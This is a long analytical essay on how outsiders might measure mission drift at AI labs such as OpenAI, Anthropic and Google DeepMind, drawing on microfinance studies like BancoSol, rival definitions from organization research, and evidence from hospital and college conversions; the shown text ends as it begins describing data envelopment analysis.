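# Measuring mission drift at AI labs with observable indicators

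## What mission drift means and which labs it is asked about

Mission drift is a divergence between what founders set an organization up to do and what it does. Scholars disagree on how to define the term, but this plain meaning is enough to begin with. The organizations accused of it usually serve a social purpose and also have to bring in money. Cornforth (2014), in *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, traces drift to heavy dependence on whoever supplies the resources and to competing demands from the different environments an organization has to satisfy. Researchers and critics now ask about drift at AI labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Several of these companies began with a promise to benefit humanity and now sell products on a very large scale.

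### A lender whose loans kept growing

People argued about mission drift in microfinance, the business of making very small loans to poor people, long before they argued about it in AI. In 1987 a nonprofit called PRODEM began lending to very small businesses in Bolivia. It relied on donors for most of its funds, which limited how much it could lend. In 1992 its leaders moved the loans into a licensed commercial bank, BancoSol, which could take deposits and borrow on the market. The number of borrowers grew from 14,300 to over 60,000 in less than three years.

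The loans grew too. *BancoSol* (1996), a case study of the bank's expansion, puts the average balance outstanding at $124 in 1987 and $162 in 1991, then $250 in 1992 and $542 in 1994, all after inflation. For a lender to the poor that looks bad, because wealthier people tend to borrow more. But average loans can rise for at least three reasons:

- The lender changes its policy, for instance to go after wealthier customers.
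- The lender learns. It might start someone who could repay $450 on a loan of $150, because it doesn't know her yet, and raise the amount as she pays it back.
- The customers' businesses grow, and they need more credit.

Only a change of policy suggests drift. Growing businesses are more or less what the lender was there to bring about.

The researchers tried to separate the causes by looking at when in a customer's history the loans grew. A change of policy should show up in the first loans to new customers. Learning should make the next few loans grow quickly, then more slowly as the amount nears what the customer can repay. Any growth after that probably comes from the customer's own success. In a sample of 259 borrowers, the average first loan rose from $96 in 1991 to $170 in 1994 and fell back to $108 in 1995. The second loan was on average 70 percent larger than the first and the third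 58 percent larger than the second, but the sixth was only 5 percent larger than the fifth. The researchers attributed some of the growth to policy and most of it to learning and customers' success, and concluded that the bank had kept to its mission.

This is plausible, but it rests on assumptions that the researchers call non-testable, since they could not observe how much borrowers were able to repay. The first-loan test is also imperfect, because a lender that has learned about its customers in general may start the same kind of person on a larger loan. First loans shrank in 1995 because the bank was worried about late repayments, so the fall is poor evidence of a renewed focus on the poor.

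The average loan balance is an *indicator*, meaning something outsiders can observe repeatedly and take as evidence of drift. It is also a *proxy*, because it stands in for how poor the borrowers are, which outsiders cannot observe directly. In the *Handbook of Microfinance*, the economists Armendáriz and Szafarz likewise start from the mission a lender advertises, which they suppose is poverty reduction, and use average loan size as a proxy for poverty.

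An indicator's *validity* is how well it tracks what it is supposed to measure. The average balance is only moderately valid, since it also rises when the lender learns or its customers prosper. The size of first loans is a better indicator. The average can also mislead because a minority of larger loans can pull it up, as happened at BancoSol, where about three-quarters of loans were very small. The median would be less sensitive to those larger loans, but *Commercialization and Mission Drift* (2001), from CGAP, a microfinance program housed at the World Bank, notes that lenders generally did not track their loans by size. CGAP therefore used averages in its survey of Latin American lenders. People often choose an indicator because the data for a better one do not exist.

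That survey also gives later figures for BancoSol. Its average balance rose from 21 percent of national income per head in 1990, when the lender was still PRODEM, to 92 percent in 1999, a 4.4-fold increase. CGAP estimated that a typical lender's average could easily double or triple as its customers matured, so BancoSol's increase was large enough to need further explanation. PRODEM, which continued as a separate lender, went from the same 21 percent to 51 percent. CGAP named two lenders that had clearly moved upmarket, with increases of about 7-fold and 14-fold, and others whose growth looked especially natural. It did not name BancoSol in either group. The case for drift seems stronger in 1999 than in 1995.

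Whether a change counts as mission drift depends on the *baseline*, the earlier mission, year or level used for comparison. According to CGAP, the first generation of Latin American microlenders set out to create jobs by promoting small businesses and never aimed at the poorest. Bigger loans to growing workshops advance that mission, but they look like a retreat from the mission of reaching the poorest of the working poor, which many later lenders took up from the start. BancoSol's owners argued constantly about how poor its customers ought to be.

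### The three labs

People ask about mission drift mainly at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lévesque (2026) compares their missions in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, and finds them remarkably similar, though the labs' legal forms differ.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015. Its stated mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and reorganized in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, now called OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects.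 According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the two bodies have the same mission. When the reorganization closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation also runs grant programs, including one for curing diseases and one for reducing the risks of AI.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It too is a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit controls it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. The founders hold a special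 share that carries just over half of the votes on most other matters.

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. *Finding humour in AI*, a page on the lab's website, states its mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but Alphabet's legal form places no special duty on its directors to pursue that aim. The lab also has two possible baselines, because Google formed it by merging two teams. By Google DeepMind's own account, DeepMind started in 2010 as a research lab trying to build general AI systems. Google Brain started in 2011, in part to explore how AI could transform Google's products, and its work now helps to rank search results and serve advertisements. A new commercial product might therefore depart from DeepMind's original purpose while fitting Google Brain's.

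Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a securities filing that Lévesque cites. It went public on November 19, raising $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, and for part of that day the market valued it at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

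Figures like these prompt questions about drift, but they can't show whether it has happened. BancoSol's lending grew tenfold in its first three years, and that growth was the most useful thing it did for its mission, since many of its customers could never have expected a loan from a conventional bank. A lab can similarly argue that sales put AI into people's hands and pay for the research. The accounts do show dependence on outside money. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). A company in that position needs investors, and this kind of dependence is one of the two pressures Cornforth describes, which is a reason to look for drift. Cornforth's paper is conceptual and doesn't estimate how often that pressure leads to drift.

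### Why outsiders need indicators

Nobody outside a lab can see its motives. OpenAI maintains that its mission "continues to guide everything we do", while Lévesque concludes that the leading AI companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market". Both are partly claims about motive, and a decision such as launching a paid product is consistent with either. Motives can be hard to identify from inside an organization too. BancoSol's board included private investors concerned for the safety of their money and other owners who acted as guardians of the mission. The bank's course resulted from the arguments between them, so there may have been no single intention behind it.

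The researchers who studied BancoSol could use the bank's records and interview its customers. Outsiders who study a lab work mostly with what the lab decides to publish, such as its policies, its research papers and its description of its own structure. A lab can stop publishing a number once it becomes embarrassing, and outsiders may then have trouble telling whether the lab's conduct has changed or only its disclosure. Some disclosure is compulsory, such as the prospectus Anthropic had to file before it could sell shares to the public. But a prospectus covers what securities regulators require, which is mostly information for investors.

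Drift is also different from harm. Roy Mersland, a professor of international business and development, and colleagues studied 66 nonprofit microlenders that became shareholder-owned banks between 1993 and 2011. They compared each bank's results with an estimate of how it would have done as a nonprofit. Average loan size, the usual proxy for drift, rose sharply. Yet the Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that annual interest rates fell by 3.9 percentage points, so people who still got loans paid less for them, though this didn't help anyone the new banks turned away. Harm can also occur without drift. By the late 1990s, so many lenders were competing for small borrowers in Bolivia that many customers were taking out one loan to repay another, according to field staff whose accounts CGAP collected. A lender could have contributed to that while still serving the people it had promised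 to serve.

A large change is not necessarily drift either. Within about four years BancoSol had a new legal form, eight times as many branches and almost entirely different sources of money, but the 1996 case study still found it serving the same part of the market. OpenAI has reorganized twice since 2015 and has stated the same purpose throughout. A lab could also keep every word of its mission and do something else. This is harder to detect at the labs than it was at BancoSol, whose mission named a group of people that a researcher could go and find. A mission to benefit "humanity" excludes nobody, and the makers of almost any product could claim that it provides some benefit.

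No single proxy is likely to be enough, so outsiders use several kinds of evidence. They look at the wording of founding documents, commitments on safety and use, and which groups benefit. They also look at how much compute, money and staff go to safety, what share of published research is about safety, and which safety staff leave. Other evidence includes the makeup and legal powers of boards, what courts, regulators and outside assessors reveal, and scorecards that combine many of these indicators.

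## Rival definitions of mission drift in organization studies

Organization researchers disagree about almost every part of the definition of mission drift. Some count only actual changes in conduct, while others count changes that outsiders perceive. Some include only unintended changes. Most, but not all, treat drift as bad by definition. Researchers also differ on whether to compare present conduct with the mission's founding text, its current text, or the organization's past conduct. The definition a researcher chooses determines what evidence they would collect about an AI lab and can determine whether an event counts as drift.

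### Divergence from a main purpose

Cornforth defines mission drift as a process of change by which an organization diverges from its main purpose. To apply this definition, a researcher has to establish the main purpose, describe what the organization did at two or more dates, and judge whether the later activity serves the purpose less well. The BancoSol study used roughly this method. The definition doesn't depend on outsiders' opinions or on intentions, so drift can be deliberate, as when a manager knowingly gives in to a large funder. Cornforth regards drift as something to prevent, and he warns that governance rules alone won't prevent it. Managers also have to handle the tension between commercial and social goals, either by keeping the two activities in separate parts of the organization or by integrating them.

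An organization that sells things in order to do good has at least two purposes, so it is hard to say which is the "main" one. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) studies these hybrids, which combine charity and business at their core. The paper is concerned with drift in one direction, in which financial aims come to outrank the social mission. Hybrids face two accountability problems, because they have to account for two kinds of performance and answer to several parties with different interests. Customers and investors can take their money elsewhere, but beneficiaries who pay nothing usually lack that leverage and depend heavily on the board. A researcher using this approach would look at what the board measures, whom it reports to, and whether complaints from beneficiaries ever change a decision.

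Ebrahim and colleagues also distinguish two forms of hybrid. A differentiated hybrid keeps its social work separate from its business. According to TriplePundit's summary of their work, it uses profits from sales to fund activities that help people other than its main customers. An integrated hybrid, as Wolf and Mair (2019) describe it, pursues its social and commercial goals through a single activity. A microlender is integrated because its loans are both the product and the benefit.

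OpenAI appears to pursue its social mission in two ways. Its business helps to fund a separate activity, the OpenAI Foundation's grants for curing diseases, and the company also maintains that ChatGPT itself does people good. Drift in the grants would be fairly easy to spot, because less money would reach the social work, but drift in the product is harder to detect because sales figures don't show whether it does people good.

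### Drift that an audience perceives

In *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), Grimes, Williams and Zhao define mission drift as a discontinuity that audiences perceive between an organization's image and its actions, so drift depends partly on the observer. They distinguish an organization's identity, meaning its central and distinctive features, from its image, which is what outsiders take those features to be.

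When an organization's action doesn't fit its image, audiences judge how authentic the action is by comparing it with that image, and how responsive it is by comparing it with what the surroundings demand. The two judgments can vary independently, so drift need not be bad. Disney drew criticism in the early 1980s for an adult-themed film that seemed wrong for a family company. When it later released a PG-13 film under its own name, industry experts thought it was recognizing that its market had changed. Blockbuster, the video rental chain, stuck to its business model while customers moved to other ways of renting films, and observers thought it unresponsive.

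Grimes and colleagues predict that audiences will more readily forgive changes that look authentic or responsive. A change that leaders plan and coordinate should look more authentic than one that seems accidental. Google's move into robotics and biotechnology had little to do with organizing the world's information, but people saw it as a deliberate extension of the company. Changes to the core of a business, meaning what it offers and to whom, should look more responsive than small changes to peripheral activities.

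Grimes and colleagues also predict which organizations will change their core. Leaders with little control over resources must please whoever supplies them, and leaders with a lot of spare money experiment without much discipline. Those in between tend to stick to what they do. A lab that raises tens of billions of dollars from investors could plausibly be at either extreme. Grimes and colleagues illustrate their theory with examples but did not test its predictions.

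Under Grimes and colleagues' definition, evidence of drift would come from press coverage, surveys and the public statements of people who follow the organization. But to measure drift, they propose comparing an organization's actions with its published mission statement and also recording audience reactions. The comparison doesn't depend on those reactions, so it is closer to Cornforth's definition than to their own.

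A definition based on perception also has the awkward consequence that an organization can avoid drifting by hiding a change well, or can drift only because outsiders misread it. BancoSol's average loan balance could have misled people in this second way. Grimes and colleagues list "containing", which means keeping awareness of the change low or playing it down, among the ways organizations respond to accusations of drift. Relying on perception is therefore a serious weakness when labs choose most of what they publish. Still, people's expectations of a lab may be more definite than a mission to benefit humanity.

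### The argument over what a mission is

Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, replied that scholars need a theory of "mission" before they can have one of "drift". They object that Grimes and colleagues assume a single purpose which everyone who matters understands and accepts. They suggest three types of mission instead:

- **Singular:** the organization pursues one mission, and drift is fairly easy to see.
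- **Segregated:** different units pursue different missions, so one group may see drift in a change that another group welcomes.
- **Integrated:** the organization tries to combine several missions into a whole, and there is no clear reference point for judging drift.

Their example of an integrated mission is a nanotechnology start-up that begins to do more scientific research. It might be drifting away from selling technology, or it might be investing in future sales. How people interpret the change depends on whether they accept the organization's account of how one goal serves the other. AI labs give such an account when they argue that revenue pays for safety research. People who accept that argument can see a new product as serving the mission, while those who reject it will probably see drift.

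The two groups also disagree about whether planned changes count as drift. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues point out that earlier scholars saw drift as slow and unintentional, and often recognized it only in retrospect. They argue that if planned changes count, drift becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary strategic change. They also expect audiences to punish a deliberate departure from a single mission more harshly than an accidental one, while Grimes and colleagues predict the reverse.

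Their evidence on whether deliberate drift attracts more blame is mixed. They cite research in which people overlook or forgive unintended violations more readily than clear, intentional ones. They also cite Nobel laureate Muhammad Yunus, who criticized microlenders for choosing to become for-profit companies. But they add that this criticism receded once people argued that microlenders needed public capital to reach more of the poor.

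Grimes and colleagues expect conflicting values to push an organization into inconsistent action. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues reply that when an organization has several missions, conflict may preserve all of them, because each has somebody to defend it. BancoSol's quarrelsome board fits this idea.

In *Beyond hybridity*, Grimes and colleagues replied that their original article had already addressed the main objection, and that competing values complicate the mission of every organization, not just hybrids. They kept the definition based on perception. They may be right about hybrids, but a researcher studying a lab still has to decide which of its purposes to track before measuring drift.

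### Changes nobody wanted, and means that become ends

*From mission drift to practice drift* (2025) takes up the older view that drift happens by accident. Practice drift is a change in how people work that arises from tensions in the organization and is "unintended, unnoticed and unwanted" by its members. A decision that leaders make openly therefore cannot be practice drift, however bad its effects. Practice drift can also be mission-neutral, meaning that practices shift without harming the mission. Both economic pressure and the mission itself can cause practice drift.

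To find practice drift, a researcher would need records of routine work over several years and evidence of what staff believed at the time, and outsiders rarely get either. At a lab, these might be the number of days testers had with each new model and interviews in which staff said that nothing had changed.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) similarly argues that AI developers may be predisposed to drift toward failure without negligence or malice, even while they complete every safety process, because the drift works through those processes. This drift toward disaster is not quite the same as drift away from a mission. The paper draws the pattern from three past technological disasters, which can't show how often the same dynamics end harmlessly.

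Sociologists described a similar process long before anyone wrote about mission drift. They called it *goal displacement*, in which a means gradually becomes the end. Robert Michels, in *Political Parties* (1911), argued that European socialist parties built large organizations to advance democracy and then put the survival of those organizations first. In 1940, Robert Merton described officials who followed rules so faithfully that obeying them became the aim. Philip Selznick, in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency for regional development. The agency won local support by letting agricultural colleges run its farm program, and under their influence it backed away from parts of its conservation policy.

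Goal displacement is bad by definition, but it doesn't require bad intentions. The officials Merton described thought they were doing their jobs. The best evidence comes from cases where the means and the end conflict, because an observer can then see which one the organization chooses. At a lab, this would happen when safety and growth required different decisions.

### When words and practice part

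*Decoupling* is a gap between what an organization displays and what it does. Grimes and colleagues describe it as adopting visible structures that suggest the organization is attending to some group's concerns, while shielding its core activities from those concerns. Their example is large oil and gas companies that advertise their investments in alternative energy far more than the size of those investments justifies.

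IESE Insight, a publication of the Spanish business school IESE, describes two social enterprises, Alpha and Beta, that had begun to drift from their missions. Both started to measure and disclose their social results. Alpha did so after engaging with people outside the organization, and it returned to its mission. Beta reported its results without that engagement. Its staff grew skeptical of the reports, people came to see them as little more than marketing, and the drift did not reverse. Two cases can't establish that outside engagement made the difference, but Beta's case shows that an organization can report on its mission regularly and still drift.

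Decoupling is a gap between what an organization says and what it does, while drift is a change over time. An organization can have this gap from its first day without ever having changed, and it can drift without a gap if its words and conduct change together. Comparing a lab's present statements with its present conduct therefore measures decoupling, while measuring drift also requires evidence from an earlier date.

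### Which baseline to use

Cornforth's definition is probably the most workable for outsiders who study labs, because it requires neither access to staff nor a survey of opinion. However, it does not specify where to find a lab's main purpose, and each possible baseline has a fault.

The founding text is a fixed baseline because nobody can rewrite it afterwards. But founders write it when they know least about the work, so an organization that holds to it strictly may be preserving an early mistake. The current text is easier to find and reflects what the organization has learned, but the organization can change it to fit what it already does. Grimes and colleagues call one way of doing this "abstracting", which means broadening an organization's claims about itself until they cover both its old activities and its new ones. In 2014 Google co-founder Larry Page suggested that the company had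 outgrown its mission statement, and it later reorganized as Alphabet. A researcher who uses only the current text will no longer detect earlier drift once the text has been revised to cover it.

Past conduct is harder to fake than either text, but growth and learning also look like departures from it, as BancoSol's larger repeat loans did. Grimes and colleagues use an organization's image as the baseline. That image combines published statements with past patterns of action, so people who remember different things about a lab will hold it to different standards.

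They do suggest a useful check on whether the mission statement changed before or after the conduct did. If the conduct changed first, the new wording looks more like an excuse than a decision. This isn't conclusive, since an organization might reasonably try something before committing to it in writing.

### Drift or adaptation: a dropped promise

Any organization that lasts will change, so a definition of drift should allow changes that the founders would have approved of. *Safeguarding purpose integrity in social enterprises* draws on a long-term study of ProCredit, a banking group with roots in microfinance. It proposes judging whether an organization's means still suit its ends as conditions change, using values that its members share and that come from its history. Organizations protect this fit with "guardrails", which regulate how they use their means, and "backstops", operational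 limits that insulate them from outside threats. The test allows for much change, but it relies on the organization's own sense of its values, which outsiders can only infer.

Golbspan Lutz, Petrini and Aguilar Delgado (2023), in *Beyond mission drift*, describe a condition short of drift. In these "spaces of vulnerability", tension between social and financial goals exposes a mission to drift that may never happen. A lab's dependence on investors is enough to fit this description, but showing that the lab has drifted requires further evidence.

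Suppose a lab's mission is to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit. It promised to give outside testers eight weeks with every new model before release, which no rival has promised. The lab's board now votes to drop the promise and publicly explains that the wait lets less careful companies take the lead. Each account of mission drift implies a test for whether this is drift or adaptation, though not every scholar states the test formally.

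| Account | Test for drift | Verdict on the dropped promise |
|---|---|---|
| Cornforth | Does the new conduct serve the main purpose less well? | Drift, unless other checks protect the public equally well |
| Ebrahim and colleagues | Have financial aims come to outrank the social mission? | Drift if revenue decided the vote and the risk to the public did not |
| Grimes and colleagues | Do audiences see a break with the image, and how authentic and responsive does the change seem? | Drift to people who relied on the promise, and none to customers who had never heard of it |
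| Earlier view cited by Varendh-Mansson and colleagues | Was the change slow and unplanned? | Strategic change, not drift |
| Practice drift | Did members fail to intend, notice or want the change? | Not drift |
| Goal displacement | When means and end conflict, does the end give way? | Displacement, if keeping up with rivals was supposed to serve safety |
| Purpose integrity | Do the means no longer suit the ends? | A failed backstop, if the promise was meant to hold under this kind of pressure |

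The accounts also treat the lab's reason for the change differently. For Cornforth, competition would explain the drift but not excuse it. Grimes and colleagues would treat rivals as part of the environment the lab must respond to, but they would expect the lab to get little credit for responsiveness, because a testing period is peripheral to what it sells.

When a lab drops a promise, its reason for doing so is the main evidence of whether goal displacement has occurred. The lab could reply that AI will be safer if careful companies stay in the lead. That might be true, and if so, dropping the promise would be a sensible adaptation. But the claim needs its own support, such as signs that the lab's position has made other companies more careful. Without that support, the same argument would justify dropping any promise that rivals hadn't made.

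The public could lose the same protection without a board vote. Deadlines might tighten so that testers get eight weeks with one model, five with the next and two with the one after that, while staff still believe the policy is in force. This is a clear case of practice drift. Cornforth's test gives the same result as it does for the vote, because the loss of protection is the same. Under Grimes and colleagues' definition, there is no drift until an outsider notices, and the lab then looks worse than if it had announced the change, because nobody seems to have been in charge. Outsiders who rely on a lab's announcements would miss this gradual change, although they would catch a board vote.

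## How drift has been measured in microfinance and other fields

An outsider has to take the same measurement year after year to notice a gradual, unannounced change. Microfinance has the longest record of such measurements. Economists have compared hundreds of lenders and followed dozens of nonprofits before and after they became shareholder-owned companies. They still disagree about whether the lenders drifted, partly because they disagree about what a larger loan means.

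### Loan size as a share of national income

The usual proxy is the average loan balance divided by national income per head. If borrowers owe $300 on average in a country where income per head is $1,000, the figure is 30 percent. Researchers take a low figure as a sign that a lender reaches the poor. Armendáriz and Szafarz trace the idea to Paul Mosley, a development economist who argued in 1996 that BancoSol was making larger loans to wealthier clients to support itself. The case study that found BancoSol faithful to its mission came out the same year.

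Dividing average loan size by national income per head makes a large difference when comparing lenders. In 2007, four of the ten largest microlenders named poverty reduction as their main mission. Their average loan was about $175, compared with $1,065 for the other six. In 2006, the averages were about 25 and 35 percent of national income per head. Much of the sixfold gap in dollars therefore came from income differences between the countries where the lenders worked.

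Average loan size is too coarse a proxy to distinguish lenders whose averages are close. BRAC, a Bangladeshi nonprofit that aims to reduce poverty, had an average loan of $188, and Spandana, an Indian company that aimed to be a leading provider of financial services, had an average of $199. Armendáriz and Szafarz point out that this $11 difference is little basis for concluding that Spandana drifted and BRAC did not.

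National income per head can also be a misleading guide to what poor people earn, especially in very unequal countries. *Financial Performance and Outreach* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2007) therefore also divides loan size by the average income of the poorest fifth of the population. It covers 124 lenders in 49 countries, sorted by how they lend. Individual lenders make each borrower responsible for her own loan. Group lenders make three to ten borrowers responsible for one another's loans, and village banks do the same with larger groups.

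| Type of lender | Average loan | Share of national income per head | Share of the poorest fifth's income per head | Women among borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $1,220 | 101% | 480% | 46% |
| Group | $431 | 54% | 163% | 75% |
| Village bank | $149 | 20% | 63% | 88% |

Here the lenders rank in the same order on every measure. Researchers often report the share of borrowers who are women alongside loan size, because women are often the poorest people in poor countries and many lenders set out to reach them. They also look at how much lending goes to rural areas, where poverty is most concentrated.

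### How the average can double without drift

Armendáriz and Szafarz object that a lender's average loan size can rise while it does what it promised. Repeat borrowers may take larger loans, as at BancoSol, or the lender may use *cross-subsidy*, lending to better-off clients and using the profit to serve poor ones.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 poor clients who owe $100 each, and 90 percent of them are women. It keeps them all and adds 250 better-off clients who owe $600 each, 40 percent of them women. A second lender starts in the same position but replaces 200 of its poor clients with 200 better-off ones.

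| | Both at the start | Lender that adds | Lender that replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor clients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Better-off clients | 0 | 250 | 200 |
| Total lent | $100,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| Average loan | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| Share of women | 90% | 80% | 80% |

The average doubles at both lenders, and the share of women falls by the same amount. Only the second has drifted by Armendáriz and Szafarz's definition, which applies only when a lender crowds out poor clients in favor of richer ones it finds profitable. Profits don't distinguish the two either, because both break even if a better-off client earns the lender $40 a year and a poor client costs it $10. The lenders differ in how many poor clients they serve, which ratios don't measure.

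Their model generalizes this point. A lender with a fixed budget chooses its number of poor clients, N₁, and of better-off clients, N₂, to maximize N₁ + δN₂. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a better-off client counts toward the mission. A lender with δ = 0 cares only about the poor, but it will still take on better-off clients if they bring in more than they cost, because the surplus pays for more loans to the poor. Outsiders can observe the clients and the loans but not δ, which is close to being a motive.

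Armendáriz and Szafarz conclude that it is very hard, and perhaps impossible, to detect drift by comparing lenders. That seems a little too pessimistic. They suggest asking whether a lender crowds out the poor as it grows, and a yearly count of poor clients would largely answer that. But researchers would first have to agree on who is poor, and lenders would have to collect the data.

### Comparing lenders with one another

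Cull and colleagues had only one year of figures from each lender, mostly from 2002. They tested whether lenders that covered more of their own costs made larger loans, allowing for each lender's age, size and type of lending. They found no significant link across the whole sample. Among lenders that lent to individuals, those that covered more of their costs made smaller loans relative to national income and served more women.

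Size mattered more. Larger individual and group lenders made larger loans and had a smaller share of women among their borrowers, and older individual lenders reached the poor less well than younger ones. Village banks showed no clear sign of either pattern. These results are consistent with growth, rather than profit, causing drift, but they cover a single year, so they can't show whether any lender changed. An old lender with large loans might have made large loans from the start. Cull and colleagues acknowledge that their data are not ideal for this question. They also chose lenders with unusually good accounts, so the sample is not typical of the industry.

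Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, used rating agency reports on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008, with several years of data on each lender. After adjusting for local prices, they found that the average loan had not grown, while income per head in developing countries had nearly doubled. Older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones, and group lending and rural lending became more common. Only the gender measure suggested drift, as fewer lenders reported a preference for female clients.

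Mersland and Strøm concluded that the microfinance industry as a whole had not drifted, even though they defined drift broadly. They count a rise in the average loan as drift even if it happens because existing clients prosper, whereas Cull and colleagues count only a turn toward wealthier people. Finding no drift under a broad definition is more persuasive than finding none under a definition that excludes most of the possible cases beforehand.

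They also tested whether high costs per client push lenders toward larger loans, since a small loan takes nearly as much staff time as a large one. Average loan size rose with profit per client, and rose even more with cost per client. If the explanation is right, Muhammad Yunus was correct that pursuing profit pushes lenders toward richer clients, but lenders could offset that pressure by cutting their costs.

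The study is weaker evidence about any particular lender. An industry average can stay flat while some lenders drift if lenders with small loans join the sample late. Mersland and Strøm say this may have happened. In one of their regressions, a lender's average loan grew with its age after they controlled for profit, cost and risk. Their tests for group and rural lending treated each lender's type as fixed for the four or five years of data, so they could not detect a lender that switched. They recommend that future studies use the average loan to new customers, which is close to what the BancoSol researchers did.

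A lender's average loan size can also depend on its surroundings. Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2009), in *Banks and Microbanks*, found that microlenders make smaller loans and reach more women where ordinary banks are more widespread, which they attribute to competition. A lender's average might therefore fall because a bank has taken its better-off clients, even if the lender is no more committed to serving the poor.

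The newest large study, *Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions*, compares for-profit and nonprofit lenders, using data on 2,102 lenders in 114 countries from 2002 to 2016. Its method is meant to deal with reverse causation, since success might lead a nonprofit to become a business. For-profit lenders had more borrowers and larger loans, and the study treats the larger loans as a sign of mission drift.

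The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The estimated effect on loan size is significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard. It is also implausibly large, because it implies that for-profit status raises the average loan by 138 percent of national income per head, when the average loan in the sample is only 75 percent of national income per head. The true effect could be anywhere from about zero to twice the estimate. The study also used a second measure, a lender's share of its country's borrowers divided by its share of the assets, and found no effect. But that measure varies so widely, from 0 to more than 10,000, that finding no effect is weak evidence that there is none.

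### Before and after a change of legal form

Drift can be measured by comparing a lender before and after it turns from a nonprofit into a company. Women's World Banking, a nonprofit network that supports lenders to women, worried that private capital was causing drift. According to MicroCapital, which covers the industry, the network compared 27 lenders that had converted with 25 similar ones that had not. It reported that women fell from 88 to 60 percent of the converted lenders' clients in the five years after conversion, and that these lenders' loans were two to three times as large as those of the others.

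That is a large drop in the share of women, but the number of women may not have fallen. A lender that grew from 100 clients to 150 while its share of women fell from 88 to 60 percent would have gone from 88 women to 90. Such growth is quite likely, because converted lenders tend to expand. *From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016) reports that Chahine and Tannir matched 68 converted lenders with 68 similar nonprofits and found that the converted ones had more borrowers as well as larger loans. It also cites Wagenaar, who found larger loans and a smaller share of women in a wider sample that included 59 converted lenders.

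D'Espallier and colleagues distrust comparisons of this sort, since lenders that choose to convert probably differed from the rest already. They compared each lender with its own past instead. Theirs is the study of 66 converted lenders that credited conversion with a fall of 3.9 percentage points in interest rates, a figure they reached in three steps:

1. They took the years before conversion and estimated how a lender's results depended on its size, its age, its number of borrowers, national income and the calendar year.
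2. They used those estimates to predict how each lender would have done after its conversion date if it had remained a nonprofit.
3. They subtracted the prediction from what actually happened and averaged the difference over the years that followed, up to the seventh.

The measure of interest rates fell from 39.5 to 33.6 percent. Rates had already been falling, so the researchers attributed only part of the drop to conversion.

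The average loan rose from $566 before conversion to $1,368 after it, but this is a simple comparison of averages, and some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. Still, conversion very likely contributed to the increase. Loans had grown modestly before conversion, then jumped in the year of conversion and the year after. They also rose relative to national income.

It is unclear whether this was drift. Roy Mersland, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the lenders might have moved to wealthier customers, or that better funding might have let them offer the same customers more suitable loans. Averages for a whole lender can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers call for more persuasive indicators of drift than loan size.

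The effects of a conversion can also begin before its legal date. Returns on assets began to decline about three years before the legal change, probably because the lenders were already preparing for it. A baseline that includes those years will contain some of the change being measured.

### Hospitals and colleges

Hospital records measure service to the poor more directly than loan balances do, because they show how many patients have Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (Joynt, Orav and Jha, 2014) compared changes at 237 US hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with changes at 631 similar hospitals that didn't. Profit margins improved by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 points at the others. Death rates among older patients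 did not rise relative to the comparison group, and the share of poor patients did not fall.

So an organization can change its legal form without drifting. But the nonprofit hospitals may already have behaved much like businesses, in which case they drifted before the study's baseline and the comparison would miss it.

Researchers have measured drift at colleges by looking at what they teach. In 1990 the economist David Breneman counted 212 liberal arts colleges in America, including only those that still awarded enough of their degrees in the liberal arts, as opposed to professional fields such as business. Baker, Baldwin and Makker re-examined those colleges in *Where Are They Now?* (2012) and found that 130 still qualified. The share of degrees awarded in the liberal arts is a good indicator because it measures the mission almost directly and colleges have to report it. But any cutoff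 is somewhat arbitrary, and a college just above it may have changed as much as one just below.

Some colleges also renamed themselves universities. Jaquette (2013), in *Why Do Colleges Become Universities?*, found that they were more likely to do so after freshman enrollment fell and after they had adopted the kind of programs that universities offer. Where the programs came first, the new name looks more like recognition of a change than the start of one, by the check that Grimes and colleagues suggest for mission statements.

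### Scoring each organization with its most favorable weights

Microlenders, hospitals and colleges all pursue more than one goal, and people disagree about how much each goal should count. *Data envelopment analysis* gives each organization a single score without settling that disagreement. For each organization, the analyst finds the weights that give it the highest possible score, on the condition that no organization would score above 1 with those same weights.

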